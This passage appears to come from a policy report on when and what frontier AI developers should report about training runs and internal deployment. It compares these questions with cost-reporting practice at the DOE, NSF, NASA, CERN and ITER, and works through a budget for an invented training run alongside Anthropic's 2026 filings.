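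Compulsory testing at fixed points reduces the problem. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows these tests to be light and automated, and the points can depend on time or the number of people with access as well as on computation. The developer still picks the points, so an outsider would need to see the list of them.

Calendar dates are simple to enforce, but if the hypothetical developer filed quarterly reports on 28 February and 31 May, its entire main run would fall between them. Officials would hear about the run beforehand only if each report also had to list the work planned for the next few months.

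### Tying reports to release

Release is a reporting trigger that everyone can see, and it comes when most of the test results are in. The company also has a strong commercial reason to complete any document required before release.

The same commercial pressure can make the report worse. Companies hurry to release models, so a report required at that moment is likely to be rushed and to take safety staff away from more important work. Requiring it at release also encourages people to think that the danger starts when customers get access. In the invented example, the developer's staff would already have been using the model for three months. If the report were burdensome enough, a company might postpone release and keep using the model internally, and the public would know less.

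One option is to set the deadline a month after release. This relieves the pressure, but customers would use the model before anyone could read about its risks. It would be better to publish the test results and safeguards that matter to users when the model is released, and the fuller account within a month.

Another suggestion is to require the full report before internal deployment, but companies want to use their new models as quickly as they want to sell them, and they start using new versions internally more often than they release them. Reporting on a regular schedule avoids this time pressure, but the latest report describes older models. That is acceptable if progress is gradual and the developer designs its safeguards for models somewhat more capable than those it has. If capability jumps within a quarter, last quarter's evidence is of little use. The most practical system is therefore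 probably a regular schedule, with an extra report required for a few kinds of events.

### What a developer could say before training

The Seoul commitments mention risk assessment before and during training but don't specify what information companies should share. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes eight items to share. He argues the burden would be small because a company already has all this information by the time it starts such an expensive run.

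Reporting a training run's expected dates would let government testers keep staff free for the end of training, and let schools and job centres prepare. Competitors could use the dates to guess when the model will be released. Officials could use the expected computation to see which thresholds the run will cross, but it also gives some indication of the developer's costs.

A description of the pre-training data could mention biological sequences, which may give a model dangerous abilities, and the steps taken against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples. Companies say their data is commercially sensitive. Belfield notes an allegation that openness might also expose copyrighted material and help people sue.

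Belfield also asks developers to report how capable they expect the model to be, including whether it will approach a risk threshold, and how they plan to monitor capability and risk during training. The forecast is probably the most useful item for anyone who has to prepare, and also the most likely to be wrong. The monitoring plan matters because the forecast may be wrong, although publishing a detailed plan could help an attacker.

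Developers would also tell officials where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how much computing power it has and what its main energy source is, which would help officials rule out secret runs. Belfield doubts that keeping locations secret achieves much for the largest sites, since satellite images can show gas turbines or a connection to a power plant. Developers would describe their physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures, and say which internal and outside groups will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

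Belfield is clearest about who the audience should be for security and for the testers. For most of the other items, he leaves the audience to be decided by weighing public benefit against commercial harm and risk, and the table applies that test to them.

| Item | Public version | Version for a trusted body |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Quarter in which the run should end | Exact start and end |
| Computation | Which legal threshold it will pass | Expected FLOP and method of estimation |
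| Pre-training data | Broad types, and whether they include biological sequences | Sources, amounts and protection against poisoning |
| Expected capability | Whether the developer expects to approach a risk threshold | Full forecast and its reasoning |
| Monitoring during training | When tests take place and who can stop the run | Test methods and known weaknesses |
| Computing cluster | Owner, region and energy source | Exact site and total computing power |
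| Security | Whether it is good enough to meet the company's commitments | Security level and specific measures |
| Testers | Names, resources and time allowed | The same, with any confidential terms |

Officials can check several of these items against one another. If the invented developer declared 100,000 chips for 90 days but only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have to explain what the chips were doing for about three-quarters of the time. For some large language models, the Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the computation, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or parts of words). A run of 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP on 65 trillion tokens would therefore mean a model with about 2 trillion parameters. This calculation is useful to inspectors, but a company might object to publishing both figures because anyone could then estimate the model's size.

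Advance information also lets people compare the plan with what happened. If a developer promised an outside tester eight weeks and gave it two, the developer would have to explain the difference in its release report.

### What a developer could say about internal use

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it performs privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. This is a clearer trigger for reporting than the moment when "staff start using" a model, and it can come early. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

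The proposal sorts the information into four categories:

- capabilities: how the model differs from public ones, and its scores on a few relevant tests
- usage: which tasks it performs, and whether it works unsupervised for seconds or for days
- safety mitigations: what monitoring exists, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool it
- governance: prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour

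If a company can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions. What behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond if it sees any? How do the model's abilities differ from those of public models? What safeguards are in place? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

One proposal calls for a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. "Significant" is hard to define. The proposal discusses a suggestion that a new report be due when something invalidates the existing safety case, and that its length depend on how much the risk has grown. This would spare companies a long report when little has changed, but it relies on the developer to notice the change and admit it. The proposal also acknowledges that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush the reports.

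### A reporting timetable

The developer of a run as large as the invented one has little time to prepare its first notice. Suppose its leadership approves the plan on 1 December 2026 and it intends to offer the model in Europe. It then knows that the run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, so its notice to the Commission is due by 15 December, eleven weeks before training starts. The notice should give the estimate to two significant figures, 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the method used. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent, which would matter for a run near a threshold but not for this one. If the developer has signed the Code of Practice, it must also confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice, by 12 January.

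If the developer instead counted the two weeks from 2 March, when the run crossed 10^25, the notice would arrive on 16 March. By then the total would be about 1.3 × 10^26, which is also above the American threshold.

The American date, 12 March, has little effect on notice because the state laws cover the company from the first day of training. Its public transparency report is not due until 1 October, seven months later.

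A fuller timetable could fill that gap with five kinds of report.

| Report | What makes it due | Date in the example | Main content and audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | Approval of a plan that will pass a threshold | By 15 December 2026 | Belfield's items in full to officials; a short public version later |
| Updates during training | 10^26 FLOP, each doubling, and the end of the main run | 12 and 24 March, 16 April, 30 May 2027 | Test results, restarts and changes of plan, to officials and reviewers |
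| Internal deployment | First privileged task, then any significant change or 90 days | Before 1 July 2027 | The four categories, with a public summary |
| Release | First availability to customers | 1 October 2027 | Public results and safeguards, with differences from the notice |
| Closing report | 90 days after release or abandonment | By 30 December 2027 | Actual dates, computation and failed runs, to officials and the public |

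Updates follow a doubling rule because capability has tended to rise with multiples of computation, so the gap between reports can grow as the run goes on. A failed run, a decision to extend training or an unexpected dangerous ability should prompt an immediate update. The second internal-deployment report would be due on 29 September, two days before release, so the developer could sensibly combine it with the release report.

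The public version of the first notice is the hardest to time. Publishing it in December would give people more than nine months to prepare, but would give competitors the same warning. Publishing it when the main run ends, on 30 May, would still give people four months to prepare.

Governments could eventually ask for more than notice. Belfield's 2024 paper describes a progression from prior notice to compulsory risk assessment, and then perhaps official approval before a run, as regulators already require for some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches. A report that can stop a project needs much stronger evidence than one that only announces it, and companies would have more reason to describe their plans favourably. Starting with notice alone would show officials how accurate developers' forecasts are before any decisions depend on them.

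## How publicly funded science projects report their budgets

American agencies that fund accelerators, telescopes and spacecraft approve projects in stages and ask for a better cost estimate at each stage. This lets officials see that a project is getting into trouble while they can still change it. But first estimates have remained poor, especially for projects unlike anything built before.

### The Department of Energy's five decisions

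The US Department of Energy builds particle accelerators and other research facilities at its national laboratories. Its rules for large projects are in Order 413.3C, *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), which replaced 413.3B on 5 August 2026. The order applies to projects that cost more than $50 million. It also binds the companies and universities that run the department's laboratories, once it is in their contracts. The operating contract for Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, includes the order with a date of 18 August.

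A project goes through five "critical decisions", numbered CD-0 to CD-4. At each one, a senior official decides whether the department should commit more money. For projects of $1 billion or more, that official is the Deputy Secretary.

| Decision | What the official approves | Cost figure | Outside check on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-0 | The need for a new facility or equipment | A rough range | Review of the range, from $1 billion |
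| CD-1 | One solution, chosen from several | A preliminary range for that solution | Independent estimate or review, from $300 million |
| CD-2 | The performance baseline | One total, with a finishing month, scope and minimum performance | Independent estimate, from $100 million; external review of the baseline, from $300 million |
| CD-3 | The start of construction | The baseline, updated for major design changes | Independent estimate, from $100 million |
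| CD-4 | Completion | Final cost, beside the original baseline | None required |

The department fixes a project's baseline at CD-2 and treats it as a commitment to Congress, but it isn't bound by earlier figures. For non-nuclear projects, the design must be mature enough to support a baseline with 70 to 90 per cent confidence. Taken literally, this means the department expects 10 to 30 per cent of such projects to miss their baselines.

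The estimate can grow substantially before CD-2. The department has to reconsider its choice of solution only if the top of the CD-1 range rises by more than 50 per cent. A project with a range of $400 million to $600 million could therefore reach $900 million without requiring this, and its managers could still describe it as on budget if it then met a $900 million baseline.

Managers have to order some equipment before the baseline exists because it takes so long to arrive. These early orders need a separate approval, and the top of the CD-1 range becomes the default baseline. AI developers also have to reserve chips early, and they could apply the same rule by naming a maximum cost when they sign the contract.

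When a project can no longer meet its baseline, the department must either end the project or set a new baseline, after an independent analysis of the causes. The Deputy Secretary must approve any cumulative increase above $250 million or 50 per cent of the original baseline, whichever is smaller. That limit is $200 million for a $400 million project and $250 million, or 12.5 per cent, for a $2 billion project.

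### Second estimates and money for surprises

The order's most transferable rule is that "a project owner should never be the sole cost estimator, at any stage". Owners want approval, which gives them a reason to keep their estimates low. The second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command.

An independent cost estimate is a new calculation from the same technical information, while an independent cost review only examines the existing calculation. A review is therefore cheaper, but more likely to repeat a mistaken assumption. The department made independent estimates compulsory at both CD-2 and CD-3 for larger construction projects in the 2016 edition of *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets*. The 2026 edition's list of requirements sets the CD-2 threshold at $100 million, but a later passage mentions the estimate only for projects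 of $300 million or more.

The department has also been trying to reduce outside checks. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy ordered changes that would let the department delegate more approvals to laboratories and limit independent reviews of projects between $300 million and $1 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the plan in *Efforts to Streamline Project Management at National Laboratories and Nuclear Sites* (2026). The department's Office of Science had already delegated approval of 20 projects to laboratory directors, who work for the contractors. Officials expected to save time and money. GAO warned that dropping some reviews could make estimates less reliable and delay the discovery of problems, though it was too early to measure any effect. The order issued three weeks later allows contractors to take over projects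 below $300 million and keeps the external baseline review above that figure.

Every agency also sets aside money, usually called contingency, for costs that it expects but cannot yet itemise. Agencies differ on whether a project's baseline includes contingency, so anyone comparing baselines has to check first. Suppose a project has $100 million of planned work and $20 million of contingency. The Department of Energy would set a baseline of $120 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for telescopes, research ships and supercomputers, would set a baseline of $100 million and hold the $20 million separately, although its ceiling for the project would still be $120 million. At the Department of Energy, "management reserve" is money that a contractor holds back from its own contract budget, while at NSF it is money that the agency keeps outside the project.

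### What managers see and what the public sees

From CD-2 onwards, Department of Energy projects report every month using earned value, the budgeted value of the work finished. Suppose a $200 million project planned to finish $50 million of work by today, but has finished work budgeted at $40 million and spent $48 million on it. The project is $10 million of work behind schedule and has overspent by $8 million. Each budgeted dollar of work is costing $1.20, so if that continues, the whole project will cost about $240 million.

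Earned value would suit the main computation of a training project well. By day 45 of the hypothetical 90-day run, the developer should have performed half of the 7.8 × 10^26 operations and spent about half of the rental cost, and both figures are easy to check. The method would work less well for experiments and reinforcement learning, because nobody can predict how much work will produce the ability the developer wants.

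The department's project office rates each project green, yellow or red in a monthly report to the Deputy Secretary. The order does not require the department to publish these ratings or the monthly data. The public can see the project data sheets for major construction, which go to Congress with the annual budget request and show past, current and planned funding. Some equipment and operating-expense projects don't have to go through this process, and the department treats the funding documents for operating-expense projects as internal.

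### The yearly reports on science projects

GAO's reports give the public a more independent account. Congress asks GAO to review the large projects at NSF and NASA regularly, and its auditors compare each project's cost and schedule with the authorised cost and earlier schedule.

NSF takes a project through conceptual, preliminary and final design, with an outside panel reviewing each phase. It then authorises a maximum cost and duration. GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026) describes the "No Cost Overrun" policy that NSF has had since 2008. The estimate at preliminary design must include enough contingency for all foreseeable risks. If costs rise beyond that, the project must normally look for savings or reduce its scope before NSF will consider raising the maximum.

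The policy achieved its aim between June 2024 and July 2025, as every project stayed within its authorised cost. However, four of the seven major projects under construction were delayed by a further 4 to 27 months, and two reduced their scope. The clearest example is a modernisation project at McMurdo Station in Antarctica, which originally included six buildings. NSF had cut it to two, and then stopped work on a vehicle centre after problems that included a misplaced foundation, leaving only a lodging building. The authorised cost remained $410.4 million because NSF had not yet revised it.

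A project can seem to be doing fine to someone who looks only at its cost. A developer could keep a training project within budget by cutting its safety tests, for example, so a budget report should show what work the money paid for.

NASA sets a project's baseline after preliminary design. By law it must report to two congressional committees if development costs are likely to exceed the baseline by 15 per cent or more, or a major milestone is likely to slip by six months. If the overrun exceeds 30 per cent, NASA must stop spending on the project after a set period unless Congress reauthorises it. These triggers are useful because they mean the agency can't delay reporting a large overrun.

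GAO's *NASA* (2026), the eighteenth of these yearly assessments, found that three of the 18 projects in development overran during the year, by $501.4 million in total. The group's cumulative overrun reached nearly $4.7 billion, almost three-quarters of which came from the Orion crew capsule. GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that three of 53 projects had accounted for almost half of all overruns since 2009, while most projects that finished development avoided significant ones. An average across many projects would therefore be misleading, and an AI developer that reported only its total research spending could hide a large overrun on one project.

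GAO can make yearly comparisons because it uses similar measures each time, but the comparisons start late in a project's life. Seventeen of NASA's 36 major projects had not reached the stage at which the agency sets a baseline, so GAO could not yet measure their overruns. Publication is also slow. The NSF report appeared in February 2026 with data from the previous July, a gap long enough to fit the whole of the invented training run.

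### CERN and the cost of finishing

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is funded and governed by its member states. Each contributes according to its national income and has one vote on the CERN Council. National delegates on a finance committee examine the annual budget, the plan for the following years and the larger contracts before the Council votes. CERN publishes its budget and plan, and outside auditors check its accounts. CERN reviews possible physical dangers from its collisions separately.

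The CERN Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in the mid-1990s with a budget of about 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator. That figure covered materials but excluded most of the cost of CERN's staff. The member states then reduced their contributions, which left the project with very little contingency funding.

In 2001, after many of the large contracts had been priced, CERN's managers recalculated the cost of finishing the machine. They found that the accelerator would need about 480 million francs more, an increase of 18 per cent, and the experiments about 50 million more. The superconducting magnets accounted for about 180 million francs of the increase.

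Delegates approved budgets every year while this problem grew. An annual budget shows whether a laboratory is spending what it planned that year, but it can look sound even if the laboratory will need far more money later. The member states therefore also needed an up-to-date estimate of the cost to complete the collider.

The Council appointed an external review committee under Robert Aymar, then leader of the international fusion project ITER. The committee reported in 2002 and found serious weaknesses in cost control and financial reporting. CERN adopted earned value, cut other research and borrowed money from the European Investment Bank. It postponed the collider's start from 2005 to 2007, and the first beams circulated in September 2008. The 18 per cent overrun was fairly small for a machine of this kind, but it caused a crisis because the governments heard about it late and the project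 had little contingency to absorb it.

### A cancelled collider, a telescope and a fusion reactor

Three other projects had much larger overruns. The figures below are approximate and use different price years, so they show only the rough size of each change.

| Project | Early estimate | Later official estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider, Texas | $4.4 billion (1987) | $8.25 billion (1991) | Congress cancelled it in 1993, with estimates above $11 billion and about $2 billion spent |
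| James Webb Space Telescope | $1 billion to $3.5 billion (late 1990s) | $5 billion (2009 baseline) | About $10 billion, with launch in December 2021 |
| ITER, southern France | €5 billion (2006) | About €15 billion (2010) | Unfinished; estimates now exceed €20 billion |

The Super Collider would have been more than three times the size of the Large Hadron Collider. Its cost rose partly because physicists redesigned its magnets, and the plan depended on foreign contributions that mostly never came. In 1990 independent estimators inside the Department of Energy put the cost well above the figure the department adopted a few months later. Congressional auditors reported in early 1993 that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and that its system for tracking cost and progress was not fully working.

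Members of Congress therefore had a fair amount of warning, and they stopped the project before spending most of the money. Cost was only part of the reason, since the Cold War had ended and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. The case still supports the rule about a second estimator, because the independent estimate was much closer to the later ones. It also shows that an agency can obtain an independent estimate and then choose a lower one, so a reporting rule should require both estimates and an explanation of the difference.

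The James Webb telescope had an approved baseline, yearly reviews and auditors, but its problems became serious enough that Senator Barbara Mikulski asked for an independent panel in 2010. The panel, led by John Casani of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concluded that the technical work was good and that the budgeting and management were at fault. The baseline had left out known costs and included too little reserve in the early years. Managers kept within each year's budget by postponing work, which raised the total cost.

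The panel estimated a minimum cost of $6.5 billion and a launch in September 2015 at the earliest. In 2011, NASA made a new estimate of $8.8 billion and a 2018 launch, which it also missed after mistakes in assembly and testing. The panel was right about the causes, but its cost estimate was more than $3 billion too low. Outside experts can also be too optimistic, particularly when the hardest testing is still to come. Anyone who publishes such a figure should say which work it assumes will go well.

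ITER's total cost is hard to calculate because its members, which include the European Union, the United States, China and Russia, provide most of the machine as finished components. Each member pays its own manufacturers in its own currency, so no single account shows what the reactor costs. The cost of a frontier AI training project may be similarly hard to calculate when a cloud company invests in the developer and supplies chips at a price that outsiders can't see.

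The ITER agreement requires an independent assessment of the project's management every two years. The 2013 assessment was severe and called for a faster change of director-general, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule. The ITER Council kept it confidential, but the *New Yorker* obtained a summary and published it in early 2014. A new director-general took over in 2015, and the project soon dropped its official plan to start operating around 2020. It now plans to start research in 2034.

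It isn't clear how much the leak changed, because the council already had the assessment and had begun to respond. But for several months the taxpayers funding ITER had an official schedule that the council's own reviewers considered unrealistic. Confidentiality may have helped the reviewers speak to staff frankly, but the council could have published the recommendations and its response while keeping the interviews private.

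### Why first estimates stay low

In these cases, people made the first estimate before the design was complete, usually while they were trying to win approval. Better reporting can't remove the problem of estimating from an incomplete design. The staged system deals with it by using ranges early and delaying a firm commitment until the design is mature. This makes the eventual baseline more accurate but doesn't improve the original estimate.

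The cost of a main training run may be easier to forecast than that of a telescope, because chip rental has a contract price and the run lasts months rather than decades, which leaves less time for inflation and political changes to affect it. But the largest overruns tend to occur in projects with new technology and an uncertain amount of testing, and reinforcement learning on a new frontier model could reasonably be described that way. A developer could probably give a narrow cost range for its main run but would need a much wider one for everything afterwards.

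### Publicly funded AI models

Public money already pays for some AI training, on a far smaller scale than at the frontier companies. In August 2025 NSF approved Open Multi-Modal AI Infrastructure to Support Science, a project led by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) to build a fully open set of models for American scientists. NSF agreed to pay $75 million over five years, and the chip company Nvidia promised support worth another $77 million.

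The money comes from the same NSF account as the research ships and telescopes. GAO mentioned the project in its February 2026 report without giving a cost, because NSF approved it after the July data cut-off. If GAO continues the series, later reports should list the project's total cost, completion date and percentage complete, as they do for other projects between $20 million and $100 million. NSF doesn't require projects of that size to use earned value management.

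Ai2 also publishes details of individual training efforts. It reported that its largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 1.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the computation for this model would cost $2.75 million. This is about 2 per cent of the $152 million pledged for the five-year project, which also has to pay for staff, data and several generations of models.

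Experiments before the final training run can also use a lot of computation. Ai2 researchers reported in 2025 that, for a set of smaller models, development work had about half the environmental impact of the final training. If electricity use is a fair guide to computing cost, a budget covering only the final runs would omit about a third of the total. Few measurements of experimental work have been published, and frontier companies rarely release anything comparable.

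Public reporting on the Swiss model Apertus covers its computation more fully than its cost. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained it on 15 trillion tokens and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. By the European Commission's approximation, the larger version took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of the invented run.

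The Apertus team reported using about 6 million chip-hours for the larger model. At Ai2's assumed price, this would cost about $12 million, but the team used Alps, a public supercomputer that the state had already paid for, so it received no such bill. The costs of the computer, electricity and researchers' pay are spread across the budgets of different institutions. A public project can therefore publish its code, data and computation without giving readers enough information to work out its full cost.

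In the United States, published figures for public computers are easier to find. NSF has authorised $457.4 million for its Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which was 27 per cent complete in July 2025. GAO reports that the project's estimated risk exposure rose from $63.4 million to $71.6 million that month, partly because of uncertain funding. A model trained there would use only part of the machine, so anyone budgeting for the model would have to state what share of the construction cost they included.

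Measuring progress on the Ai2 project may be harder than measuring its spending. A building is complete when people can use it, and a telescope must meet minimum performance figures. NSF could set minimum scores for the models, but a score that looks demanding when a five-year grant starts may be easy for almost any model by the end.

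## Drawing up a public budget for a training project

The quoted cost of a frontier model is usually the cost of its final large training run. A budget for the whole project also has to cover experiments, failed runs, staff, data and tests, which together can cost several times as much as that run. Frontier developers don't publish such budgets, so the worked example here rests on assumptions, some of which can be roughly checked against published figures.

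### The lines of the budget

The invented developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the main run costs $648 million. The other amounts are guesses at what a project of this size might need.

| Line | What it pays for | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 216 million chip-hours | 648 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | Computation for practice tasks and scoring | 400 | 13% |
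| Experiments and abandoned runs | Computation for trials, repeats and failures | 1,300 | 41% |
| Staff | Pay of researchers and engineers | 600 | 19% |
| Data | Licences, cleaning, examples written by people | 150 | 5% |
| Safety testing | Specialist testers and their computation | 55 | 2% |
| Outside review | Independent reviewers' fees | 15 | Under 1% |
| **Subtotal** | | **3,168** | **100%** |
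| Contingency | 20% of the subtotal | 634 | |
| **Total** | | **3,802** | |

The final training run is about a fifth of the $3.2 billion subtotal. Experiments are the largest item and the easiest to leave out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research the year before, and that the final runs of released models took only a minority of it. At Ai2's published ratio of development to final training, about one to two, experiments would come to only $324 million in this example. Frontier companies probably experiment more than a non-profit does, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

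This line also covers the cost of failures. The cluster costs $7.2 million a day, so a failure that forced the developer to repeat ten days of training would waste $72 million, slightly more than the project spends on safety testing and outside review combined. Abandoning the run on day 60 would waste $432 million.

The staff line would pay 600 people $1 million each for a year. For comparison, Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's whole workforce at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Pay at AI companies is hard to budget for because much of it comes as shares. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), an Epoch AI study, found that research staff accounted for 19–33% of the development costs of a few well-known models if shares are excluded and 29–49% if they are included. The invented budget is at the bottom of the range that excludes shares.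 Raising staff to 29% of the total would add about $450 million. A developer should say whether it counts shares, and value them when it grants them, since a later rise in the share price would make an old project look more expensive.

It is similarly unclear what belongs under data. A developer can pay people to write practice tasks or use computing power to generate them with a model. It could reasonably list that computing power under either data or experiments, as long as its next budget does the same.

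A flat 20% contingency is simple but probably wrong for every line, since the cost of the main run is much easier to estimate than the cost of the work around it. The developer could instead add 5% to the estimate for the main run, 40% for reinforcement learning and experiments, 10% for staff and data, and 50% for testing and review, where a result may need investigating. This would raise the contingency to about $820 million and the total to $4.0 billion. Separate rates would also show readers which costs the developer is least sure about.

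### Owned and rented chips

Suppose the developer buys its 100,000 chips, with servers and networking, for $40,000 each. It pays $4 billion upfront, more than the whole budget above. Because the chips will still be useful after the run, accountants spread the price over the chips' working life (depreciation). If the chips last four years, the 90-day run's share is $247 million. Electricity adds about $24 million, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. With another $65 million for the building and its operators, the run costs $336 million, about half the rental price.

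Part of the gap is the rental company's profit and its allowance for chips that sit idle. The owner's figure also leaves out the cost of borrowing $4 billion, which at 8% a year would add $79 million over the 90 days. The owner's figure depends heavily on how long the developer expects the chips to last. Depreciation for the same run would be $329 million with a three-year life and $164 million with a six-year life.

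If the developer applied its ownership cost to all the computation in the project, the subtotal would fall from $3.2 billion to about $2.0 billion. The budget should therefore give the number of chip-hours (here about 783 million for the three computing lines) as well as the money, the price per hour, and how the developer arrived at that price. It should also name the chips, because chip-hours on different models aren't equivalent.

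Real contracts can combine features of owning and renting. Anthropic described its contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that it has five-year leases with the chipmaker Broadcom for about $161 billion in rent, which it can't cancel unless Broadcom defaults. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A contract with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion can be cancelled at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic.

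With commitments like these, a developer could argue that an extra training run costs almost nothing because it has already paid for the chips. It could also price the run at the rate for its most recently rented capacity, which could be much higher. Anthropic says short-term computing usually costs more per unit. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that the company obtained $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter and named it as a main cause of that quarter's operating loss. An average price across all the developer's computing would be the fairest basis for a project budget, since otherwise the cost would depend on which chips the scheduler assigned.

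### Anthropic's accounts

The best public evidence of what a frontier developer spends is the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. A company must publish a prospectus before it offers shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025.

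Tom's Hardware estimated how much of this bill went to building models by subtracting $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. That left at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use. The figure is a journalist's calculation from the filing, and it combines three activities that a project budget would separate.

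Spending has risen quickly since then. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over nine months, out of $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to an amended filing of 2 November reported in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for 2025.

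These figures show the size of the company's effort, but outsiders can't divide them by project. At $3 per chip-hour, $5.93 billion would pay for nine main runs like the invented one. Anthropic might have trained one very large model and several small ones, or spent most of the money on experiments. The company says it manages compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It names its chip suppliers but not the percentage of its capacity each provides. Readers therefore can't work out the cost or chip-hours of any one model, or the amounts spent on abandoned runs, safety testing and outside review.

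Sharing a pool of chips across projects is sensible because it lets staff move chips to wherever they are most useful. A developer can still keep separate accounts for each project. The software that assigns chips to jobs normally records who used them and for how long, so the developer could label each job with a project and add up the hours. Jobs that serve several projects would need a rule for dividing their hours, but the final training runs should be easy to label.

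Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) both warn that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the same day Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which makes its figures more reliable than an executive's remark in an interview. But disclosure under securities law is based on what investors need to know, which is mostly whether the company's revenue will cover its commitments. Investors will keep receiving company-wide figures in its regular accounts, and have little reason to ask what one model cost.

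Less information is available from OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, summarises OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified. They show costs of $34 billion, nearly half paid to Microsoft, and revenue of $13.07 billion. OpenAI did not publish the accounts through the SEC, and the summary gives no cost for any individual model.

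### Estimates from outside

Since developers rarely disclose what a model cost, researchers estimate it. They first calculate the chip-hours by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run. If the developer hasn't given those figures, they divide an estimate of the total FLOP by the speed the chips probably achieved. They then put a price on the chip-hours.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated training costs in three ways. Its main method added 23% to the purchase price of the chips for the network connecting them, counted the value this hardware lost during the training run, and added electricity. A simpler method multiplied the chip-hours by cloud rental prices, and gave estimates about twice as high on average. The researchers expected it to overestimate, because frontier developers mostly own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. The most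 detailed method covered the whole development of a few models, including experiments and staff. When the researchers counted company shares as part of staff pay, computing hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total and energy for 2–6%.

Three cost figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, differ widely but could all be correct. The study estimated that the final training run cost about $40 million by the depreciation method and that the chips cost about $800 million to buy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the model had cost more than $100 million, without explaining what he included.

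The errors grow when the researchers also have to guess how the run went. An outsider who knew only that the invented run used 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and which chips it used, would have to assume how efficiently the chips worked. The run would have needed 166 million chip-hours if they achieved 65% of their peak speed, and 309 million if they achieved 35%. At prices between $1.50 and $3 per chip-hour, the estimate could range from about $250 million to $930 million. The true rental bill was $648 million, so the estimate could be wrong by more than half even with the correct FLOP total.

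Estimates of this sort are good enough to show that costs are growing by large multiples, but not that one company's model was 30% cheaper than another's. They are weakest on experiments and failed runs, which leave few traces outside the company, so the public depends on developers to disclose those costs.

### DeepSeek's small numbers

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek said the figure covered only the official training, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

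In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering and that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Many people took $5.6 million to be the cost of building a competitor to the best American models, and compared it with the hundreds of millions or billions that American companies were spending. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Investors may have had other reasons to sell, but the low figure was central to the discussion.

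DeepSeek probably reported its figure for V3's final training run honestly, and it published enough for outsiders to check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters, the European Commission's approximation gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over the 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training, that is about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, well below the H800's peak speed.

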